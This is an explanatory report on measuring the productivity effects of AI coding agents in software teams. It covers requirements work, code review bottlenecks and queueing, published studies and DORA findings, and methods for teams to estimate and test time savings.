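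Some of the work of writing instructions for an agent was always part of development. Someone had to decide, for example, what the page shows for an unknown address, and developers often made such decisions while typing the code. With an agent, they have to make them earlier. The only extra work is writing down background that a colleague would already have known, and a team can reuse much of that by putting it in a guidance file.

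Making decisions during requirements work instead of coding can distort the time savings measured for both phases. Suppose a feature used to take one hour of requirements work and nine hours of coding, and now takes three hours of requirements work and four of coding. Measured separately, requirements work takes two hours longer and coding takes five hours less, while the feature as a whole takes three hours less.

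| | Before | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Coding | 9 hours | 4 hours |
| **Total** | **10 hours** | **7 hours** |

With the agent, coding appears to take 56 percent less time and requirements work three times as long. The overall saving of 30 percent is the useful figure, because a team that looked only at coding would overrate the agent, while the requirements result alone would make a product manager want to drop it.

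Agents can also take over some specification work. One XITASO product owner connected Claude Code to the project's task list and source code, and could then ask whether a requirement was feasible and draft acceptance criteria, the conditions a finished feature has to meet, without waiting for a meeting with the developers.

This may save a lot of time, but the developers no longer take part in the conversation that shapes the requirement. They may have to ask about it later, or misunderstand it and not ask. A generated specification can also be harder to use than a short one. When a product owner at the same company uploaded a story without checking it, a developer objected to its highly technical description.

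### Copilot users and project management

One large study seems to show that AI reduces the time developers spend managing projects. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) examined the public GitHub activity of maintainers of popular open-source projects from July 2022 to July 2024. GitHub gave free access to Copilot to maintainers whose projects ranked above a secret cut-off. The researchers compared maintainers just above the cut-off with those just below it, because the two groups should be very similar.

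Developers with free access to Copilot devoted a 5.4 percentage point larger share of their activity to coding and a 10 point smaller share to project management. They also worked with fewer people. Hoffmann and colleagues think these developers solved more problems with Copilot instead of asking others for help.

These findings do not show that planning became faster. The study's measure of "project management" covers activity such as handling issues, organising project boards and reviewing pull requests, but not interviews, meetings or most of what a product manager does. It also counts actions rather than hours, so a developer who closes five issues in ten minutes is recorded as doing more project management than one who closes a single issue after a week of negotiation.

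Management's share of a developer's work can also fall while the amount of management work stays the same. If a developer goes from 50 coding and 50 management actions a month to 75 coding and 50 management actions, management's share drops from 50 to 40 percent. The researchers report that their results also hold for absolute numbers, so this probably isn't the full explanation. But developers who do less management work aren't necessarily doing it faster. Other maintainers may have taken it over, or it may not have been done at all.

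The effect is also hard to believe because of its size. Near the cut-off, free access raised the share of developers who ever used Copilot from about 10 to 16 percent. Without free access, project management made up about 40 percent of activity. Even if every Copilot user had started from that level and stopped managing projects completely, the average would have fallen by only about 6.5 points, less than the 10-point difference. Either Copilot users had done far more project management than other developers, or something besides their own use of Copilot contributed.

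The finding may still matter to these developers' colleagues, because reviewing other people's pull requests was among the tasks that shrank. If a maintainer writes more code and reviews less, colleagues may wait longer for their changes to be merged.

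## Reviewing and releasing code

AI agents have increased the amount of code developers submit for review far more than the amount of finished software. Two large studies from 2026 found this gap, one in companies and one on GitHub. In the companies, the time until a colleague approved a change also rose by more than half.

### From pull request to release

When the web shop's developer opens a pull request, a server builds the software and runs the automated tests. If they pass, the change waits until a colleague has time to read it, and often waits again after each round of comments and corrections. Once the colleague approves the change and the developer merges it, it waits for the next release. Many teams give a new release to a small share of customers first and withdraw it if errors increase.

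A review that takes half an hour of reading may therefore come back after two days, and waiting times can grow much faster than the number of pull requests. Suppose the web shop's team can review an average of 10 pull requests a week, and that pull requests arrive at random times and vary in length. In the simplest queueing model, the average time in weeks from submission to approval is 1 / (capacity − arrivals), with both measured in pull requests per week.

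| Pull requests arriving per week | Average time until approval |
|---|---|
| 8 | 2.5 working days |
| 9 | 5 working days |
| 9.5 | 10 working days |
| 12 | Keeps growing |

The time doubles between the first two rows because reviewers with little spare time take a long time to catch up after a busy day. If an assistant saves a day of coding on each change but raises the number of changes from 8 to 9 a week, the average change is ready a day and a half later than before. At 12 changes a week, the review backlog grows by two pull requests every week.

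No team would let the review queue grow forever. People might spend more time reviewing, read less carefully or submit less code, and the model can't predict which.

### Comparing early and late adopters

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses company data from Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing the work of engineering teams. The data cover code activity, calendars, staff records, AI use and issues tracked in Jira. An issue counts as resolved once its code is in use, so resolved issues are closer to finished work than pull requests are.

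The companies adopted AI tools at different times, so late adopters can serve as a comparison group for early ones. In a hypothetical example, company A introduces an agent in March and company B in September. By the summer, A's pull requests have risen from 100 to 140 a week, and B's from 100 to 110. A would probably have gained about 10 without the agent, as B did, so the estimated effect is 30 pull requests a week, not 40.

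This works only if the two companies would otherwise have developed alike. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing depends on how long security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take, which plausibly has little to do with a company's growth. But a company might also buy agents as part of a wider push to ship faster, and the estimated effect of the agents would then include the effects of the whole push.

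The estimates apply to whole companies, including developers who rarely use the tools. That probably makes them lower than estimates for individual users.

### Two versions, two answers

The results changed a lot between the August 4 and November 14, 2026 versions. The November figures below come from Woodruff's commentary, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026). *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), from the German podcast Software Architektur im Stream, gives the same numbers of companies and developers. The August figure for review time comes from a French news report, *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*.

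| After adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 718 | 655 |
| Data until | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | 30% more | 44% more |
| Pull requests | 23% more | 35.7% more |
| Resolved issues | No clear change | 13.7% more (borderline) |
| Review time | 49% longer | 56.1% longer until approval |

The August version supports the claim that agents produced more code but no clear increase in finished software. The November version reports an increase slightly larger than 12 percent, the most that the August estimates allowed, but this increase is hard to distinguish from chance.

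The difference could come from the five extra months of data, with better agents, or from the change in the set of companies, so subtracting one column from the other does not reliably measure progress since March. In both versions, finished work rose much less than code did, and reviews took longer.

For the August version, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and the average predicted time didn't change. This suggests that the count wasn't hiding a real gain from developers taking on larger issues.

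Earlier AI assistants, such as autocomplete and chat, had little effect. In August, they raised pull requests by an estimated 5 percent, though this could be due to chance. In November, their effect on resolved issues was essentially zero.

### Where the coding time went

According to Woodruff, the November version reports that pull requests waited 59.9 percent longer for a reviewer, and that the review itself then took 58.5 percent longer. Reviewers also wrote 38.6 percent more comments per change.

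The number of pull requests waiting for approval must have grown even more than the delay, because on average it equals the number that arrive each day times the number of days each one waits. If arrivals rose by 35.7 percent and the time until approval by 56.1 percent, a typical company would have about 2.1 times as many pull requests waiting as before.

Companies responded partly by shifting people's time from coding to review. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7 percent and labour spent on review rose by 43.4 percent. A developer who used to code for 20 hours a week and review for 10 would then spend 4.5 fewer hours coding and 4.3 more hours reviewing, which would use up almost all the time saved. If the same developer had reviewed for only 5 hours, about half the saving would remain. Nobody recorded working hours directly, so the percentages are less certain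 than the counts of pull requests.

Hiring more reviewers may not help much at first. People who already knew the code did 82.8 percent of the reviews. (Woodruff describes 17.2 percent as what random selection would produce, but since the two figures add up to 100, it may be the share of reviews by people who didn't know the code.) A new colleague at the web shop could read the reset code on the first day but wouldn't know that the support desk's tool has its own sessions.

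The number of bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. With 35.7 percent more pull requests, that would mean about a quarter fewer reported bugs per pull request. This is surprising because the Faros records showed bugs per developer growing quickly. Woodruff points out that companies that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that the study has no data on outages.

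### From lines of code to releases

In the other large study, Demirer and colleagues followed individual developers on GitHub. They found that all three generations of assistant together raised the number of commits by about 180 percent, but the increase was much smaller in later stages of production.

| Increase in | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
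| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | About 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | About 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | About 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | About 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | About 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – | About 30% |

The totals are sums of separate estimates. The autocomplete figures describe people who adopted Copilot in 2022, and the others people who adopted agents in 2025. Nobody followed one group of developers through all three generations.

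Lines of code are the least meaningful measure, because agents often write longer code than necessary. Autonomous agents stand out at the pull request stage because they open pull requests themselves. Their cell for releases is empty because they can't publish releases.

The effect on releases also varied by tool. Releases rose by 29 percent among people who adopted Claude Code, while the estimates for adopters of Codex or GitHub's own interactive agent were close to zero.

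### How far the matching can be trusted

The researchers matched each adopter with someone who had opened a pull request on the same date a year earlier and had been similarly active in the preceding weeks. They compared each person's output with that person's own average before that date. They chose matches from a year earlier because many apparent non-users in 2025 were probably using AI privately. However, other differences between the two years can look like effects of AI.

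People may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project, which would bias the results. To check for this, the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Docker adopters made 23 percent more commits in the long run. Some of that may be a real benefit of Docker, but even if all of it were bias, most of the 109 percent increase for interactive agents would remain.

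The averages also give every developer the same weight, however much they produce. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55 percent, but together they make only 11 percent more commits. Interactive agents raised commits by 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 percent among the most active quarter, so weighting the four quarters by their usual output lowers the overall increase from 109 percent to roughly 70 percent.

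The release figures cover a much smaller group because the method requires a baseline, which excludes everyone who hadn't published a release in the weeks before adoption, including people who published their first one thanks to an agent. Developers who publish releases are probably more active than average, and active developers gained less at the commit stage too. Part of the drop in gains from commits to releases could therefore come from comparing different people, although Demirer and colleagues found the same pattern at different levels of activity.

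Releases also vary in size. If the web shop publishes a release every second Tuesday, the number of releases will stay the same even if each contains three times as many features. Some of the decline in the table may therefore come from fixed schedules rather than slow reviews. Chen and Stratton counted resolved issues, which avoids most of this problem.

Finally, all of these figures measure output in public projects, not hours worked. If a developer finished the usual work in four days instead of five, the figures would show no effect, even though the developer had saved a day. They would also show a large productivity gain for a developer who published 30 percent more releases by working every weekend.

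### More apps, but no more use

Demirer and colleagues also checked whether the extra software reached users. New apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser more than doubled from 2023 to mid-2026, to about 13,000 a month. Google's Play Store recovered only modestly from a long decline, and SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

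Total use didn't rise with the number of apps. For each month's new apps, total ratings or downloads in the first three months were flat or falling. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 percent.

The new apps may be worse, or people may not find them because search results and people's free time haven't doubled. The data can't separate these explanations. They also have little bearing on the web shop, because its customers don't choose between competing password resets.

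### Why more code adds so little

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect with the production chain described in the first section. Their explanation depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one input (the previous stage's output) can make up for a lack of the other (new effort). At zero, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are useless. At very high values, either input can replace the other almost completely. The researchers estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which is fairly close to zero.

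An invented case with two inputs shows what this means. Code and human review effort both start at 1 and have equal weights. If review effort stays at 1 while the amount of code, X, grows, the output Y is

Y = (0.5 × X^−3 + 0.5)^(−1/3)

The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25, and (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. Doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, and tripling it by about 24 percent. As X grows further, the first term shrinks towards zero and Y approaches 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26, so no amount of code can raise output by more than 26 percent. With an elasticity of 1, tripling the code would have raised output by 73 percent.

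By the same formula, reviewing becomes more valuable once the code triples. Ten percent more review effort then adds almost 10 percent to output, up from about 4.5 percent before.

The researchers' best-fitting version uses unequal weights, with 0.75 on the previous stage's output, which puts the limit for a single stage at 59 percent. Given autocomplete's 228 percent increase in lines of code, this version predicts 54 percent more files, 30 percent more commits and 9 percent more releases. The measured increases were 51, 36 and 10 percent.

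The fit is good, but the researchers chose both values to match these results, and they call the exercise suggestive. The limit also assumes that human effort stays fixed, but in the companies Chen and Stratton studied, people moved from coding to reviewing. An assistant that helped with review would also act directly on the scarce input.

### Can AI shorten the review?

Some evidence suggests that AI can help developers resolve pull requests faster. The 2025 study by Collante and colleagues compared GitHub pull requests that mentioned help from GPT models with others that didn't. The median time from opening to resolution was 9 hours for the assisted pull requests and 23 hours for the rest. But developers chose when to use a model and when to mention it. If they did so mostly for small changes or in active projects, those pull requests would have been resolved quickly anyway.

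AI reviewers, which read code changes and comment on them, are already common. According to GitHub figures cited in Osmani's *Agentic Code Review*, Copilot has carried out more than 60 million reviews, and an agent takes part in more than one in five reviews on the site. These figures don't measure whether AI reviewers save developers time.

Among the companies in Chen and Stratton's November version, 79.1 percent had adopted AI review tools. People still did most of the reviewing, and approval took much longer than before agents arrived. The tools hadn't removed the bottleneck by August 2026, though the delay might have been longer without them. To find out, a company would have to choose at random which pull requests get an AI review before a human one, then record how long people spend on each and which faults they miss.

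An AI review saves time only if it lets the human reviewer skip something. Otherwise the generated comments are more to read, like ChatGPT's warnings about requirements in the previous section. An AI review probably helps more before a colleague reviews the code, because the developer can fix the obvious mistakes and avoid a round of comments.

### Which of the agents' changes get accepted

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, examined 9,428 pull requests that agents had opened in popular Python projects on GitHub by November 2025. Pull requests for narrow, clearly defined tasks generally had higher and more stable acceptance rates than those for tasks that required a lot of context. The difference shrank in the last quarter of each project's period of agent use.

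Acceptance also varied greatly between agents. The percentages here follow from the paper's counts.

| Agent | Pull requests | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6,057 | 90% |
| Claude Code | 219 | 76% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,259 | 69% |
| Cursor | 541 | 54% |
| Devin | 1,355 | 38% |

The overall merge rate of 77 percent mostly reflects Codex. Reviewers merged only about 55 percent of the other four agents' pull requests. Codex's higher rate doesn't show that it writes the best code of the five, because the agents open pull requests at different stages. Copilot's agent opens a draft pull request when it starts work, so a failed attempt can count as a rejection. With Codex, developers can look at the result first and discard a bad one before opening a pull request. Developers may also have given the agents different tasks.

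A colleague can spend half an hour reviewing a pull request that ends up rejected, but spends no time on changes the developer discards before review. If 55 percent of an agent's changes are merged and every change takes 30 minutes to review, the team spends about 55 minutes reviewing for each change it keeps. If 90 percent are merged, it spends about 33 minutes.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from people. The agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs, or slightly less likely. This is encouraging for merged code, but all of it had already passed whatever checks the projects use, so the result is weak evidence of how good the agents' first drafts were.

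### Faster delivery and more failures

Merged code can still fail after release. DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys technology professionals every year about how their teams deliver software. It measures throughput (how quickly and how often changes reach users) and instability (how often a release fails or needs an unplanned repair).

In DORA's 2024 report, a 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5 percent decrease in throughput and a 7.2 percent decrease in stability. In the 2025 report, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with more instability. These are correlations between survey answers, so other differences between teams may explain them. For instance, teams that adopt AI eagerly may take more risks in general.

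Larger changes may be part of the reason. DORA suspected in 2024 that AI makes it easy to put too much code into one change, and larger changes are slower to review and more likely to break something. An industry developer quoted in *Coding With AI* (2025) described writing three to four times more code but submitting it in fewer, larger pieces. If the web shop releases twenty changes at once and the checkout fails, any of the twenty could be the cause.

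DORA's results and the steady number of bug reports in Chen and Stratton's study don't necessarily conflict, because a failed release that the team withdraws within ten minutes may never lead to a bug report. Neither shows how much time the failures take. A team that releases twice as often and repairs 10 percent of its releases instead of 5 does four times as many repairs, and the time spent on the extra repairs should be subtracted from the time the assistant saved.

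### Waste to remove or a check to keep

People draw opposite conclusions from the review bottleneck. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that traditional human review is now unnecessary because agents can serve every purpose of a review more cheaply and handle far more code. Monperrus considers requiring people to review agents' work a dead end, because it doesn't scale and gives little real assurance.

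Woodruff thinks the slow reviews show that code review is working under a heavy load. In his view, reviewers receive more changes of lower quality, but they catch the faults and send the changes back, which is why bug reports haven't risen. Days earlier, he had written that most teams approve generated code with little scrutiny, but he withdrew that claim after reading the study.

The longer reviews and extra comments fit his new interpretation, as does the August finding that a larger share of changes needed revision. But nobody checked what the comments were about. Some may have prevented an outage, while others may have asked for a better variable name or for an explanation of code that its author didn't understand. The lack of change in the number of bug reports also fits Monperrus's view if the agents' code was already good enough.

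Whether a review is worth the time depends on how many serious faults are left for the reviewer to find. Suppose a review takes 30 minutes, one change in ten contains a fault that would later take ten hours to deal with, and the reviewer notices half of these faults. The review then saves an average of 30 minutes of later work, so it breaks even. If agents' drafts contain such faults twice as often, the same review saves an hour. But if automated checks first remove three quarters of the faults in those drafts, the review saves only 15 minutes and is no longer worth doing just to catch such faults.

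Human review is therefore more valuable when drafts are worse or automatic checks are weaker. Drafts and checks are both changing quickly, and no study in this report measured how many faults people still find after an AI review. Until someone measures this, Monperrus's claim is hard to accept for code where a single fault could be very expensive.

Reviews also spread knowledge of the code, a benefit that counting faults doesn't measure. Willison quotes an analysis that identifies three real bottlenecks in software work: deciding what to build, verifying and taking responsibility for the result, and the deep understanding that both require. He finds that AI helps with deciding and verifying, but that the value of his work still depends on how well he understands the problem and the solution. If agents wrote and reviewed all of the web shop's code, the team might have nobody left who could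 tell whether the agents' decisions made sense.

The two sides disagree less about the time pull requests spend waiting for review. This wait does not help reviewers find faults, so shortening it saves elapsed time without weakening the review. Teams can shorten it by submitting smaller changes, reading their own generated code before requesting review, and setting aside time for reviews every day.

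Setting a target for approval time would be riskier. Chen and Stratton's model, as Woodruff reports it, predicts that software output will rise by 57.8 percent by 2031 if reviewing continues at its present pace, and by 341.4 percent if it speeds up as much as coding. These five-year forecasts are very uncertain, but they could tempt a manager to demand faster approvals. Reviewers can meet such a target by reading less, and the manager couldn't tell from approval times alone whether reviewing had really improved.

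A team can set different review rules for different kinds of code. The web shop could merge a spelling fix on the help page as soon as the tests pass, and leave the review of a new column in an internal report to an AI. A colleague who knows the login system should still read every line of the code that checks reset links and ends open sessions, even if that delays the change.

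## How to estimate and test the saving in one's own team

A team can estimate how much working time an assistant saves if it knows how it divided its hours before it had the assistant and roughly how much the time spent on each kind of work has changed since. This doesn't require an experiment, and two weeks of light record-keeping are enough for a first estimate. A test that could confirm a small saving may take a year, so the estimate should come first.

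### From a time log to an estimate

The first step is to record where working time goes. The published shares for coding differ by a factor of about three, so a borrowed figure could make the estimate badly wrong. People remember a week poorly, so it is better to ask what they are doing at random moments. If the web shop's five developers each answer a phone prompt five times a day for two working weeks, the team gets 250 answers. If 75 of them are "coding" or "testing", the share is 30 percent, give or take about 6 points. Managers should take part too, because engineering leaders in Atlassian's 2026 survey reported spending more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output, according to InfoQ.

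Next, the team lists the tasks the assistant will touch, with boilerplate separate from hard bugs, and makes a cautious estimate of the time saved on each. Timed studies of similar work are a better guide than developers' impressions. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) cites Stanford research on tens of thousands of engineers, in which AI raised productivity by 35 to 40 percent on simple tasks in new projects, but often by 10 percent or less on complex old code. A 40 percent gain in productivity means the same work takes 29 percent less time, so the team should convert such figures to time saved before using them.

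Then it adds the extra work. The developer's own specifying and checking belong in the saving for the task itself. Colleagues' reviews, repairs after release and the upkeep of guidance files go on separate lines, so that nothing counts twice. The sum is:

total saving = (share of time × proportional saving, added up over all tasks) − time added elsewhere

All the shares are percentages of working time before the assistant arrived. Here is an invented example for the web shop:

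| Work | Share before | Change | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and testing | 30% | Halved | 15 points saved |
| Review | 10% | 40% more | 4 points added |
| Everything else | 60% | None | 0 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **11% saved** |

In a 40-hour week, that is 4.4 hours per developer. The team could do about 12 percent more work in the same hours, which is within the 10 to 15 percent that Bain reports for teams using assistants.

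The shares limit how much time any tool can save. If coding and testing took no time and nothing else changed, the web shop would save 30 percent, a speed-up of 1 / (1 − 0.30), or 1.43. A tool that made coding and testing ten times as fast would already give a speed-up of 1.37.

The result depends heavily on the saving the team assumes. If the assistant cut coding and testing time by a quarter instead of a half, the net saving would be 3.5 percent. If it cut that time by only about 13 percent, the extra review would take up all the time saved. It's worth calculating a low and a high case before telling anyone a number.

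Teams that already use agents can easily get the shares wrong. METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours a day coding with an agent, working four times as fast as by hand, and another four hours in meetings. Without the agent, the day's work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours, so the researcher is 2.5 times as fast overall. Entering coding's share of the current day, 50 percent, into the formula gives a speed-up of only 1.6, because the formula needs the share coding would have taken without the agent, which is 80 percent.

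### Allowing for an early dip

DORA expects most organisations to become less productive for a while after adopting AI, because people have to learn the tools and check the generated code, and testing and approval have to adapt to more changes. It calls this dip and recovery a J-curve, after the shape of the letter.

DORA's sample calculation assumes a 15 percent drop for three months, followed by the benefits. These figures are placeholders, and the guide says the depth and length of the dip "remain unpredictable". DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), the notes to a podcast episode, describes a dip in the first one to three months, which readers could mistake for a finding.

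Even a short dip in productivity takes time to make up. A team that loses 15 percent for three months falls almost half a month's work behind. If it then saves 12.5 percent, DORA's sample figure, it needs another 3.6 months to catch up. A team that ran its test in the first quarter would conclude that the assistant slows people down. But a manager could blame the dip for any disappointing result, so the team should decide in advance when the dip has to be over.

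The same sample shows how much an estimated financial return can depend on one assumption. It describes an organisation with 500 technical staff, each of whom saves about an hour a day, net of the time spent checking the output. The first year costs $8.4 million, mostly for training and the dip, and brings in $11.6 million, a return of 39 percent. But the calculation counts time savings for the full year, including the three months of the dip. Counting them for only nine months reduces the return to about 6 percent.

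DORA calls the figures a high-uncertainty estimate and suggests trying several scenarios. With its example multipliers, the return ranges from a loss of 26 percent to a gain of 109 percent. Hours are a more useful measure than dollars for a team that mainly wants to know whether the assistant saves time.

### Choosing a test

Four designs are practical, and each suits a different situation.

| Design | What it needs | How it can fail |
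|---|---|---|
| Randomise tasks | A list of tasks with time forecasts, and people willing to do half of them without AI | Developers hold back the tasks they want AI for |
| Randomise people | Many developers, some of whom go without AI for weeks | People refuse, or one group happens to be faster |
| Staggered rollout | Many teams that get the assistant at different times | Keen teams go first, or something else changes at the same time |
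| Fixed tasks | The same tasks for everyone, and people who haven't done them before | The tasks don't resemble normal work |

Randomising tasks suits a small team best, because each developer works both with and without the assistant. The team writes down each task and forecasts how long it would take without the assistant, and only then flips a coin to decide whether the developer may use the assistant. The team also needs to record tasks that nobody finishes, or the comparison may leave out the hardest ones.

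Developers held back some tasks from METR's second trial, which made its results unreliable. A team can reduce this problem by asking developers to list the tasks they hold back, with forecasts, so that it at least knows how much work the result doesn't cover. METR also suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, since people may accept two weeks without AI more readily than six months.

Randomising people instead of tasks avoids bias from the choice of tasks, but METR warns that it makes refusals a bigger problem and real effects harder to detect. In a team of five, the result could depend on which group gets the fastest developer.

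A company that introduces the assistant in stages should draw lots to decide which teams get it first. Alenezi (2026), in *How AI Changes DevOps Performance*, tested a staggered rollout on 5,000 simulated teams, where the true effect was known. A common statistical method underestimated the effects by 8 to 16 percent. It can go wrong when effects change over time, partly because it compares teams that have just received the assistant with teams that already had it. Comparing adopters only with teams that don't yet have the assistant avoids that problem.

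### How many tasks a test needs

Task times vary so much that small tests reveal only large effects. Becker and colleagues had 246 tasks in METR's first trial, and their confidence interval still ran from 2 to 39 percent more time with AI. That interval implies that task times varied around what the forecasts predicted with a standard deviation of about 0.62 on a logarithmic scale, so roughly a third of the tasks took less than 54 percent or more than 186 percent of the expected time.

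If the web shop's tasks are equally unpredictable and half of them get the assistant, the standard formula is:

number of tasks = 4 × 7.85 × 0.62² / (log of time with AI ÷ time without)²

The constant 7.85 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. The last column assumes that the five developers together finish 20 tasks a week.

| True saving | Tasks needed | Duration |
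|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 1,100 | 54 weeks |
| 20% | About 240 | 12 weeks |
| 30% | About 95 | 5 weeks |
| 50% | About 25 | Just over a week |

A year-long test to detect a 10 percent saving makes little sense, because the models will change several times before it ends. A test with 40 tasks could reliably detect only savings of about 42 percent or more, so the assistant may still be very useful even if the test shows "no significant difference".

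The forecasts take a minute per task and are worth making. Becker and colleagues found a correlation of around 0.6 between forecast and actual times. If the correlation is the same on the logarithmic scale, a team that skips the forecasts needs about 56 percent more tasks to estimate the saving with the same precision.

The other designs need more people than most teams have. If 10 percent of the variation in task times comes from differences between developers, and each developer does 20 tasks, randomising people would take about 35 developers and 700 tasks to detect a 20 percent saving. Giving each person one fixed task would take about 290 developers, judging by the spread in Google's trial of 96 engineers.

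In Alenezi's simulations of staggered rollouts, 12 teams were enough to detect a change in how often teams release software. It took about 50 teams to detect a change in the share of releases that fail, and about 400 to find out which kinds of team suffer most. These numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they suggest that a single team can't learn much about reliability by comparing the months before and after adoption.

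Alenezi cites a published study of one team that did this with 42 changes over two sprints (short, fixed periods of work). The failure rate fell from 14.3 to 8.7 percent, a difference of roughly one failure if each sprint had about 21 changes.

A small team can learn more by testing the parts of its estimate than by testing the total. Detecting the web shop's overall saving of 11 percent would take about 900 tasks, but about 25 would show whether coding time halves, and about 110 would show a 40 percent increase in review time per change, if review times are equally unpredictable. The team can then put both results into the formula. It still has to count pull requests separately, because comparing individual tasks doesn't show whether the assistant has led people to submit more pull requests.

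### Recording time when several agents run at once

A developer who supervises three agents for an hour has worked for one hour, not three. METR tried recording working time automatically by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting each window in which the developer typed at least one message to any agent.

Suppose a developer writes to agent A at 10:02 and 10:38, to agent B at 10:04 and 10:52, and to agent C at 10:31. These messages fall into three different ten-minute windows, so the developer's working time is 30 minutes. Counting each agent separately would count two of the windows twice and give 50 minutes. When two tasks share a window, the team can split its ten minutes between them.

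This method misses time developers spend reading code without typing, and it counts ten minutes for a message that took ten seconds. Developers should therefore manually record longer periods of checking. The agents' running time should count only towards elapsed time.

METR used the method on 5,305 transcripts that seven of its staff produced with Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long the same work would have taken by hand, and the ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13. METR treats these as soft upper bounds. The model's estimates were typically off by a factor of two or three, and usually too high. Some of the work also had little value. In a sample of eight pull requests from one person, about half of the estimated time by hand went to work that person wouldn't have done without AI.

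The person with the highest ratio ran more than two agents at a time on average, while the others mostly ran one. A trial that makes people do one task at a time may therefore understate what they gain. A team could instead randomly assign each developer whole weeks with or without AI, and let them run as many agents as they like in the AI weeks. The developers would have to fix their task lists before learning which weeks are which, or they might save tasks that suit AI for the AI weeks.

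### Measures to keep together

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) identifies 187 different measures in research on assistants and developer productivity, although individual studies typically use only five. A team can also manage with about five, if each one captures something the others miss.

| Measure | What to record | What it misses on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Working time | Hours people spend on each task, including review | Waiting |
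| Elapsed time | Days from the request to the release | How much work anyone did |
| Rework | Hours spent redoing or repairing recent changes | Faults that nobody has noticed yet |
| Defects | Faults that reach customers, and how serious they are | Time spent preventing them |
| Finished features | Requests that customers can now use | How large or useful they are |

The team should start recording baseline measures before it adopts the assistant, or at least before it changes anything else. DORA also stresses this, because nobody can reconstruct a reliable baseline afterwards.

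Rates can mislead even when they are correct. In one of Alenezi's simulated teams, AI-generated code raised releases from 3.6 to 5.2 a week, but planned releases stayed at 2.5, and the entire increase was unplanned repairs. When the same team used agents for testing and operations instead, the share of releases that failed dropped from 23.5 to 16.7 percent, but the number of failures per week fell by only 5 percent because the team made more and smaller releases. It's therefore best to record the number of failures as well as the rate.

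Lines of code are a particularly poor measure. In METR's first trial, developers produced 47 percent more lines per forecast hour when they could use AI, yet their tasks took longer. Reported hours are little better on their own, as the fall from 68 to 26 percent in Atlassian's surveys suggests. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the reported gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times.

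Viktor Farcic, one of the hosts of DevOps Paradox, thinks most technical measures are too easy to game and would rather track money, such as the share of prospects who become customers. That may suit a whole company over several years. But the web shop's sales also depend on prices, advertising and the season, so one could hardly tell from them whether five developers had each saved four hours a week.

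### Deciding what to change

Before trying to save more time, a team should find out how it has used the time already saved. Bain found that companies often fail to redirect saved time to more valuable work. If the web shop's developers save 4.4 hours a week and nobody plans how to use those hours, they may spend them on generated tests and small tools that nobody asked for.

The formula helps to compare the next steps. The web shop could gain another 3 points in any of these ways:

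| Change | Assumption | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| More AI for coding and testing | The saving there rises from 50 to 60 percent | 3 points |
| Changes that are easier to review | Review grows by 10 percent instead of 40 | 3 points |
| Clearer requirements | Misunderstandings cost 6 percent of all working time, and the team halves that | 3 points |

Using more AI on the same task is the right choice if developers still do much of it by hand, the agent's attempts usually succeed, and reviewers have time to spare. If the extra output increased review work by 70 percent instead of 40, the additional review would cancel the whole gain.

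Smaller changes help when reviewers put off long pull requests or miss faults in them, but they can add reviewing time. Alenezi's model assumes that splitting a 400-line change into four equal parts doubles the share of faults that reviewers notice and adds about half to the total reviewing time. Nobody measured these exact figures, but the trade-off is plausible because a reviewer has to understand each part separately.

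More review capacity mainly reduces waiting time and has little effect on working time. In the simple queueing model from the previous section, a team that can review 10 pull requests a week and receives 9 takes an average of five working days to approve each one. If it makes time to review 11, the average falls to two and a half days. Similarly, in Alenezi's simulation, AI-generated code shortened the time from commit to release by 13 percent in a team with spare review capacity and lengthened it by 10 percent in a team without it.

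Some of that capacity can come from automation. According to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), as the number of code changes grew, Spotify changed how it tests software, monitors it and withdraws faulty versions. The report doesn't show how much time this saved.

Clearer requirements help most when developers build the wrong thing quickly. To check for this, the web shop could record why reviewers sent back each of the last twenty returned pull requests. If twelve came back because the issue left out required behavior, such as whether a password reset ends open sessions, a faster agent would only produce the wrong version sooner. The product manager could spend ten more minutes on each issue for a month, and the team could then count the returned pull requests again.
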